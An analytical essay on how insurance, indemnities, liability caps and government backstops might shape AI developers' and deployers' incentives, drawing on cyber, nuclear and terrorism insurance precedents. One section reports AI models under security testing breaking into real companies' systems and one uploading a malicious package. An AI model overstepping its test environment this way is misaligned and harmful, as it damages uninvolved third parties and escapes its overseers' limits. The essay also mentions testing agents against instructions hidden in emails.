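Lawyers have made it harder for insurers to learn from attacks. After an incident, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, because opponents could use that information against the insured company in court. The insurer's claims records then lack the facts needed to work out which safeguards prevent attacks.

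Trout agrees that this has happened, and says some lawyers have stopped outside investators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. This may reduce the damages the insurer pays while making the next attack more likely. Both sides therefore support laws that require companies to report incidents and safeguards. Trout says disclosure rules have already pushed cyber insurers and their customers back towards preventing harm.

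The same problem could easily arise with AI. If a hiring tool turns out to reject older applicants, the employer's lawyers may advise against a thorough written analysis of why. The vendor would then have less information for fixing the tool, and other employers would keep using it.

### Whether AI insurers can do better

In his 2026 reply, Trout argues that cyber insurers have started to solve their information problem. They used to rely on a yearly questionnaire, but now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through arrangements with cloud companies that already hold much of the data. AI insurers could do something similar by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. Testing a chatbot this way is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant.

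This works well for some failures. An automated test can check every night whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an email, because it is clear what the agent should have done. Answers about sheep feed are harder to check because someone first has to know the correct ones. Cheap tests also don't remove the competitive pressure Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because a customer may still prefer an insurer that asks less of it.

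Trout also argues that insurance can help even when insurers can't tell careful customers from careless ones, because premiums can rise with the scale of a company's operations. If an insurer charges $40,000 for an agent that handles a million calls a year and $80,000 for one that handles two million, each extra call costs the company 4 cents. A company that earns less than that per call will limit its use of the agent. The premium limits how much the company uses AI but gives it no reason to use AI more carefully.

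Cyber insurers have priced their overall risk well enough. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, US cyber insurers had a loss ratio (losses as a share of premiums) of 32.4 percent. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums after an unexpected wave of ransomware. Trout blames the pandemic for the rise and notes that the ratios later recovered.

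An insurer can lower its loss ratio by preventing attacks, but also by raising prices or excluding the most expensive attacks, so the profits don't show that customers became safer. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers relied partly on exclusions and low limits for disasters, and that their overall results are weak evidence of how accurately they priced individual customers.

Insurance may even have encouraged some attacks. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that when insurers pay ransoms, they help fund more attacks, which increases demand for insurance. This argument applies to some AI losses, such as deepfake fraud, where criminals might choose victims they know are insured, but not to ordinary wrong answers, because a model doesn't make more mistakes when its user has insurance.

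### Kenneally's 92 percent

Erin Kenneally found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92 percent of AI incidents, which seems to imply that insurers have little to offer. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes her method. She took incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 from sources such as the AI Incident Database. For each one, she judged whether a standard control, if already in place, would have prevented or materially reduced the harm. In the remaining 8 percent, the controls would have helped only partly.

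Kenneally's result follows largely from which incidents she counted. One of her examples is a legal citation that an AI system made up. A stronger login could not have prevented it, because nobody broke into anything, and a database of AI incidents will contain many cases like this. The result also depends on her own judgement of each case. A second person coding the same incidents might have found more that a standard control would have helped with.

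The figure is good evidence that insurers can't simply reuse their cyber checklists for AI, but it doesn't show that insurers can't reduce AI losses. A lawyer who looked up the citation would have caught the error, and an insurer could require that check. The figure also doesn't measure how well cyber controls prevent ordinary cyberattacks.

Kenneally found that the controls were weakest against some of the worst harms. Harmful outputs made up a small share of the incidents but a disproportionate share of the most severe ones. So an insurer trying to prevent the largest losses would need to test a model's outputs and actions, as well as who can log in to it.

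### Who has a reason to be careful

The vendor and the deployer can prevent different failures. The deployer can check answers, limit an agent's permissions and avoid using a model for jobs it does badly. The developer, which is often the vendor, can choose better training data, test the model before release and fix faults that affect every customer. A contract or insurance policy can encourage one party to take care while discouraging the other from doing so.

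| Arrangement | Deployer's reason to use the model carefully | Vendor's reason to improve the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright indemnity with conditions | Strong for the conditions, weaker for other precautions | Strong, because the vendor pays for copying that gets through |
| Cap at twelve months' fees | Strong, if the deployer can afford the loss and spot the errors | Weak, unless customers pay more for a safer model |
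| AI exclusion in the deployer's insurance | Strong, if the deployer knows about it and could pay | Mostly unchanged |
| AI policy that the deployer buys | Depends on the deductible and conditions | Weak, unless the insurer's terms differ between models |
| Performance guarantee that the vendor insures | Weaker for the errors it covers | Depends on how far the premium follows the error rate |

The conditions on a copyright indemnity give a deployer a good reason to switch on filters and, under Microsoft's rules, to test its application, but less reason to go further. If the hardware retailer has met every condition, spending an extra day comparing its leaflet with published manuals mainly saves the vendor money. The retailer still has some reason to check, because it would lose the printing costs if it had to withdraw the leaflet.

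An indemnity gives the vendor more reason to prevent copying. If a better filter prevents ten claims a year that would each have cost $600,000 to defend, the vendor saves $6 million a year. But the vendor might also save money by hiring better lawyers or writing stricter conditions, neither of which prevents copying. Trout and Schwarcz and Wolff found a similar gap between liability and harm in cyber insurance.

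A fee cap leaves most of the loss with the deployer. That works well enough when the deployer can prevent the failure, as the feed company could have done by checking one number, but badly when the failure is a hidden bias that only the developer has enough data to find. The cap also gives the vendor's insurer little reason to look for such faults, because the insurer owes no more than the vendor does. If the feed company can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the other $4.8 million of harm.

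The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2025, commenters giving their own views, not the institute's, replied that insurance probably won't work unless the law also makes the companies liable. A cap in the contract can't limit claims by people outside it, such as the daughter in the drain-cleaner case, so the vendor still has a reason to prevent those injuries. That reason is weaker if the customer has agreed to repay the vendor and can afford to.

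A deployer that knows its insurance excludes AI should become more careful, because it must pay for its own accidents. But according to Kenneally, most companies haven't bought AI policies and have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. A company that doesn't know it has lost coverage is no more careful than an insured one, and its victims may find that nobody can pay them.

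Even a company that knows its policy excludes AI claims may not take more care if it couldn't pay a large claim anyway. An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to help prevent AI accidents through advice or inspections.

Whether an AI insurance policy makes the deployer more careful depends on what the insurer checks. A policy that requires a person to approve payments over $500 can make the use of an agent safer, but one with a short questionnaire and a low deductible could easily make it less safe.

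Insurance for deployers can also weaken vendors' incentive to test their models. In the earlier example, each feed company would pay $15,000 more for a safer model because it expected to save $24,000 in losses. If an insurer covers those losses and charges the same premium whichever model the company uses, the company saves nothing by choosing the safer one. The vendor can then no longer charge more for it and loses its reason to run the tests. An insurer could restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $20,000 for users of the safer model.

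Munich Re charges less for performance guarantees on models that perform better, so a vendor can save money by improving its model before buying one. Once the policy starts, the vendor has less to lose if the error rate rises, because the insurer reimburses what it owes customers. The vendor still has some reason to limit errors, since its premium could go up at renewal and it could lose customers who are tired of correcting bills.

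The insurers that test AI systems mostly deal with companies that have built a product for a particular use, many of them on another developer's model. An insurer can make a billing vendor restrict its inputs or add a human check, but it has no contract with the developer that trained the model. That developer will notice only if insurers charge more for products built on its model and enough customers switch as a result. Of the arrangements in the table, the copyright indemnity puts the most direct pressure on large developers, because they make that promise themselves.

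### Evidence from AI companies

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 that an indemnity or an insurer has made any AI company safer. Trout argues mainly from older kinds of insurance, as do Schwarcz and Wolff. AI policies are new, few have led to public claims, and companies rarely explain why they changed a safeguard.

ElevenLabs comes closest to showing that insurance makes a firm more careful. AIUC seems to have influenced how the company tested its voice agents, since ElevenLabs had to test them on simulated failures to get a certificate. To show that the agents became safer, AIUC would need to report which simulations they failed, what ElevenLabs changed, and whether the agents then failed less often with real callers. Even then, ElevenLabs might have run similar tests without the insurance, because business customers often ask for proof that a product is safe.

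Microsoft's copyright commitment could provide evidence on a larger scale. It probably leads some customers to test their applications for copied output when they otherwise wouldn't. But they have to show Microsoft the results only when they make a claim, so even Microsoft may not know how many run the tests or act on what they find.

Armilla may already have more useful records from its hundreds of evaluations. If some systems failed at first and passed after their developers fixed them, Armilla could publish the number of such cases, the faults it found and the error rates before and after the fixes.

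## Losses too large for insurers, and proposals to cover them

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a disclosure required before selling shares to the US public, Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that an AI accident could be too big to insure. It said its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

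### How much the warning reveals

A warning to investors is weaker evidence than an indemnity. An indemnity costs a vendor more if its model copies more, but a warning costs every company about the same, whatever it believes. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that hid an important risk, so lawyers include almost everything. Anthropic's list of risks runs to more than 90 pages, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. It includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside the usual warnings, as Nolan notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

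A company selling shares also has a reason to sound safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. The website The State of AI had predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of more familiar business risks, because these warnings are meant to tell investors how they might lose money. The insurance warning fits that prediction, since it treats a catastrophe as a cost that Anthropic might have to pay itself.

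Companies often warn that their insurance might be inadequate. Anthropic went further and doubted the capacity of the whole insurance industry, but that doubt is about how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. A company could honestly say the same thing if it thought the chance of such an accident was one in a million. Anthropic's doubt about insurers' expertise is a little more revealing, because it suggests that insurers don't understand the risk well enough to price it.

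The head of cyber insurance at Liberty nevertheless called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Insurers would learn more from how much cover Anthropic had tried to buy and what price it was willing to pay. Comparing the warning with OpenAI's offering documents would also help. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on both companies' documents. If OpenAI's lawyers use nearly the same sentence about insurance, the wording probably reflects legal caution more than anything Anthropic knows about its own models.

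Anthropic's financial disclosures are better evidence. Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that the company told investors that some of its indemnities have no cap, that insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive, and that insurance had not paid all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic paid from its own funds. Insurers therefore left Anthropic with part of a loss that was large but far from catastrophic.

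### Self-insurance and captives

OpenAI had also found cover hard to buy. In October 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Another person who knew the policy said the figure was much lower. Its sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

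OpenAI and Anthropic both considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by then and Anthropic $32 billion, according to Semafor. A firm can set money aside more formally through a captive, an insurance company that it owns and uses to insure itself.

Suppose a developer puts $2 billion into a captive and then loses a $5 billion lawsuit. The captive pays $2 billion and the developer pays the other $3 billion, so the group is no better off than if it had kept the money in the bank. But the developer can't easily spend the captive's reserves on computer chips, so victims have a better chance of collecting at least $2 billion if the developer fails. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which brings in outside money. Without reinsurance, nobody outside the group has a financial reason to check whether the developer is careful.

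Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes how captives, a form of self-insurance familiar from mining and oil, are growing quickly among companies that build data centres and changing the market for physical risks. The largest cloud companies may start to bypass ordinary insurers, according to International Business Times' *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (2026). These captives cover damage to buildings and equipment, not harm done by a model. Insurers have long experience of fires and storms, so their hesitation over data centres shows that the size of a loss can deter them even when the danger is familiar.

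### Harm to people with no contract

In 2026, several developers' models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in. Google also confirmed one.

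The companies whose systems the models entered were not customers in these tests, so the vendors' copyright indemnities did not cover them. The fee caps did not apply either, because these companies had never agreed to them.

Suppose a model under test breaks into a logistics firm's systems, and the firm spends $400,000 on investigators and loses $2 million in business while the systems are down. The firm's cyber insurance might pay, since for the firm this is an ordinary break-in. Its insurer could then sue the developer for the whole amount, because the firm has no contract with the developer that caps liability. In the drain-cleaner case, the retailer's insurer could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. But without a contract, the logistics firm's insurer may also lack the easiest legal claim, and US negligence law often gives victims nothing for purely financial losses like this one.

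A developer also has less commercial reason to prevent this kind of accident, because its customers gain little when it protects a stranger's servers during a test. Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophic accidents whose victims are not customers. The reported incidents were far from catastrophic, but a more capable model could do much more damage in the same way.

### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

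Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm:

expected harm = 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

expected payment = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster would prevent $250 million of expected harm. It would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. The developer also gains nothing from reducing the harm unless it falls below $100 billion. An emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $500 billion to $150 billion would spare the public $350 billion, but the developer would lose everything either way.

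Such a developer also has little reason to buy full insurance, even if someone offered it. A policy covering the whole $500 billion would cost at least $500 million a year, while the developer's expected payment without it is only $100 million. Anthropic warned investors about the limited supply of insurance, but demand may also be too low.

Whether a developer installs a safeguard can depend on the legal standard. A developer that is liable only for negligence owes nothing if it takes the care that courts require. If courts required a safeguard that cost $80 million and halved the chance of disaster, the developer would install it to avoid the whole $100 million expected payment. Under strict liability, the same safeguard would save it only $50 million, so it would not install it. This advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing which safeguards to require, which is hard with a new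 technology.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies combine several. OpenAI's reported coverage of $300 million is 1.5 percent of Trout's estimate, which suggests that the $20 billion limit applies to risks insurers know well and that an AI developer could not buy that much today. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover houses, cars and factories. A $500 billion accident would use up nearly half of it.

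With $20 billion of insurance, the developer in the example could pay victims $120 billion instead of $100 billion, or 24 cents for each dollar of harm instead of 20. The same insurance would make a much bigger difference for a start-up with $5 billion, because it would raise the money available to victims fivefold, to $25 billion.

When Trout published these estimates in December 2025, he thought a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt many start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. By October 2026, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could pay $20 billion itself. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power. If it went bankrupt owing victims $500 billion and suppliers $300 billion, and they split the $131 billion in proportion to what each was owed, the victims would receive about $82 billion.

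Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that developers' inability to pay is not the main reason they take too little care. He thinks the race for market share matters more, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. His conclusion seems plausible for a $20 billion loss, which the largest technology companies could afford. It is less plausible for a $500 billion disaster, when many more developers would be unable to pay and private insurance would do little to help.

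### Beck's argument and the terrorism market

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that when insurers refuse to cover a technology, they show that its dangers can't be controlled. He took their refusal to cover the worst nuclear accidents more seriously than engineers' assurances that the plants were safe, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. On this view, Anthropic's warning and the AI exclusions would be an admission that nobody controls AI.

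*Catastrophe Risk, Insurance and Terrorism* (Ericson and Doyle, 2004) examines the insurance market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and within months most US states had let insurers exclude it from business policies. Some specialist insurers kept selling terrorism cover at high prices and with low limits, although they had little data for setting those prices.

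In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million. The government pays only if industry-wide losses exceed a threshold, and the programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

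Cover returned because the government limited insurers' potential losses in November 2002, even though terrorists had not become easier to control. This is good evidence against Beck's argument. Insurers had refused cover because they couldn't afford another attack or price the risk of one, and their refusal did not show whether airport security worked.

But private insurers did not return to the whole market on their own, so Beck was at least right that some dangers exceed what they can carry. The argument also fails in the other direction. If a refusal to insure a technology proved that it was out of control, then a policy should be some evidence that it is safe. Yet for decades, insurers sold ordinary liability policies to asbestos companies, whose products went on to kill many thousands of people.

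### The nuclear precedent

Proposals to cover AI catastrophes usually follow the model of nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more.

Nuclear operators must now buy the maximum private insurance available, about $500 million per site, from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. The two layers total about $16 billion. Above that, Congress decides what to do. As the number of reactors grew, the operators' contributions replaced the government's original promise.

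Reddy argues that these shared contributions gave every operator a stake in the others' safety and helped bring about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants. But the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island seems to have mattered more, since Congress created the shared contributions in 1975 and operators founded INPO only in 1979, after the accident. INPO became powerful enough to bring down a utility's chief executive. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how it did so by taking warnings that managers had ignored to the company's board and the nuclear regulator.

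In that paper, Trout proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was negligent, but only up to a cap. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would get victims more money than they would receive now. He also doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

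Victims could still go unpaid. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the $16 billion available for a nuclear accident in the United States. A cap of $200 billion would be ten times Trout's own estimate of what insurers can cover, so most of the money would have to come from other sources.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make the nuclear industry's system for covering accidents harder to copy. A reactor stays in one place, and its operator needs a licence before starting it. An AI developer can run a model in many countries at once, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. The operators of more than 90 US reactors can share the cost of an accident, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models.

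### A mutual owned by developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Kvist and Trout proposed that developers form a mutual insurer that would set safety standards, review its members' accidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that lawsuits do these jobs badly because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without experts establishing what went wrong.

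If five developers formed a mutual and agreed to share losses of up to $20 billion equally, an accident that used the whole sum would cost each of them $4 billion, whoever caused it. Each would have good reason to ask what the others were testing and how. They would have a stronger reason to watch one another than US nuclear operators do, since the owner of a single reactor pays only about 1 percent of the shared nuclear layer. But the developer that caused the accident would also pay only $4 billion of the $20 billion, which would weaken its incentive to prevent one, so the mutual would have to supervise its members well enough to compensate.

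Mutuals have handled large liabilities before. Clubs of shipowners insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But they have thousands of ships between them, and one sinking does little harm to the other owners' business. A major AI accident might frighten customers away from every developer while their mutual was asking them for billions of dollars.

The most serious objection is that the companies the mutual supervises would also own it. They could agree on lenient standards that cost none of them much, or on demanding ones that keep out new competitors. A reckless developer might not join. Nuclear operators answer to a government regulator as well as INPO, and a developers' mutual would probably need similar outside pressure. All three proponents stand to benefit through AIUC if developers have to buy more insurance, although a mutual might also compete with commercial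 insurers.

### A narrow insurance mandate

A law could solve the problem of reckless developers that refuse to join. Trout recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, since customers already push companies to prevent routine ones. The mandate would encourage a single specialised insurer or a mutual. It would not accept a captive that insured only its owner, because a developer could then comply by moving its own money between two accounts.

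Existing insurance policies leave a gap for such a mandate to fill. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe. He also cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the question's examples of this research included biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that work on catastrophes is especially neglected, although the survey measured opinions rather than developers' spending.

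A mandate would also help with the winner's curse, in which the developers that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they spend the least on avoiding it. A compulsory premium would make them pay now for a risk they would prefer to ignore. Car insurance provides a second argument for a mandate. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits that requirement with giving insurers a reason to fund their crash-testing institute.

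Car insurers can learn from thousands of collisions a day, while an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no claims to learn from. It would have to estimate each step towards a disaster and multiply, as nuclear insurers do. Suppose it puts the yearly chance that criminals steal a model at 4 percent, the chance that they then try to use it for a large attack at 10 percent, and the chance that the attack succeeds at 25 percent:

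0.04 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.0037 to 2.7 percent. The fair premium for $20 billion of cover would then be between $740,000 and $540 million a year. The errors would probably partly offset each other, but an insurer couldn't count on that.

This uncertainty is the main difficulty with any mandate. If insurers charge very high premiums or refuse cover, the law in effect bans development, and private companies decide who may build advanced AI. If politicians press insurers to keep premiums low, the mandate gives developers little reason to be careful. A country that wants to ban or slow AI development could do so more openly through ordinary regulation.

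### A government backstop

Private insurance can't cover a $500 billion loss under any of these plans, so several proposals would have the government cover the largest losses. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) suggests three layers: compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. CSIS favours a backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act and introduced in stages.

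The existing terrorism programme would not cover most AI accidents, because it pays only for acts that the government certifies as terrorism. Its limits in covering cyberattacks are already under discussion. FDD (2026), a US think tank, told the Treasury in May that the market was unlikely to solve the problem of one attack hitting thousands of organisations that share infrastructure. An AI model that thousands of businesses use poses much the same problem.

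How a backstop affects developers depends on whether they pay for it. The table uses the earlier example of a developer with $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $500 billion in harm. It assumes that premiums equal the average payout, and that government cover replaces the developer's own liability above $20 billion.

| Arrangement | Paid to victims after the disaster | Paid by taxpayers | Developer's expected cost per year |
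|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 billion | Nothing | $100 million |
| Compulsory $20 billion policy | $120 billion | Nothing | $120 million |
| Policy plus free government cover | $500 billion | $480 billion | $20 million |
| Policy plus government cover at a fair premium | $500 billion | $480 billion, less past premiums | $500 million |

A free government backstop is the best arrangement for victims, but it gives the developer less reason to be careful than having no insurance would. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover some of its payments later. Weakening the incentive to be careful matters less for terrorism, because a building's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. Copying the programme for AI would be a mistake, because a developer has a great deal of influence over what its model can do.

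Trout suggests that the government charge developers a premium based on risk, even for disasters too large for any claim to be paid afterward. The premium would work as a tax on dangerous development, and the government could spend the money on safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so a premium of $500 million a year would be less than 1 percent of its sales at that rate. But officials would have no better way to find the right price than private insurers do, and developers would lobby for a low one.

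CSIS proposes introducing the backstop in stages to keep it from becoming a permanent subsidy. The precedents are mixed. By the early 1980s, the nuclear industry's own money had replaced the government's promise to operators. Congress meant the terrorism programme to last about three years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2027. A growing number of reactors took over the cost of the nuclear scheme. If AI development stays concentrated in a few companies, a backstop for AI seems more likely to be extended repeatedly, like the terrorism programme.

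Investors could supply some of the missing money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but let the issuer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. Regulators could require developers to issue them to get a licence. The bonds' prices would show publicly how risky investors thought each developer was, whereas insurance premiums are private. But a bond needs a trigger that everyone can verify, such as an earthquake's magnitude. Investors and victims could argue for years over whether an AI model caused a power cut.

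### The other CSIS measures

The backstop is one of four measures that CSIS recommends. Another is a database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the claims history they lack. The database would depend on companies reporting their incidents, which they have obvious reasons not to do. After the break-ins of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory ones. Even complete reports would teach insurers little about the cost of catastrophes, because they would cover only events that have already happened.

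The US terrorism programme describes hypothetical attacks to insurers, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud platforms, and asks what each would cost them. AI Frontiers published a proposal to do the same for AI. The exercise could show that many insurers would have to pay for the same accident, but not how likely that accident is.

CSIS also wants a working group of state regulators at the NAIC. The group could encourage states to agree on a definition of generative AI, and such a definition would have helped the manufacturer with the faulty brake parts. But the NAIC can't make states adopt its model laws. Clearer definitions also wouldn't give insurers more money to cover losses, so this measure would do more for everyday claims than for catastrophes.

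The last measure is a system of licensed private verifiers that would check developers' safety for the government. AI Frontiers objects that a verifier has nothing at stake if it approves an unsafe model, whereas an insurer that approves one may have to pay for the harm. This is a good objection if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, because a lenient verifier will attract more business. Making insurers rely on the certificates would help, if they could refuse the ones they didn't trust.

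### What developers ask of legislators

Developers have mostly asked lawmakers to limit or redirect their responsibility. In its March 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, Google argued that a developer often can't see or control how others use its model and shouldn't be responsible for their misuse. OpenAI asked the government to protect developers from differing state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperate with federal authorities. US injury claims rest mainly on state law, so the effect on victims would depend on which state laws that protection covered.

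Anthropic took a different position in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. It asked legislators to remove most enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred, and to hold companies liable if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. Such liability is weakest for the catastrophes the bill addressed, because a developer can't pay for damage that costs several times what it owns. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by November 2026 Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Sellers adds that the company's position on liability may matter most to insurers. Unlike liability, checks before release don't depend on how much money a developer has.

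Google's argument resembles the reasoning behind the vendors' contracts. It is reasonable when a customer ignores a warning or gives an agent too much access, but it doesn't apply to the break-ins during testing, because the developer chose the task, set up the network and ran the model itself.
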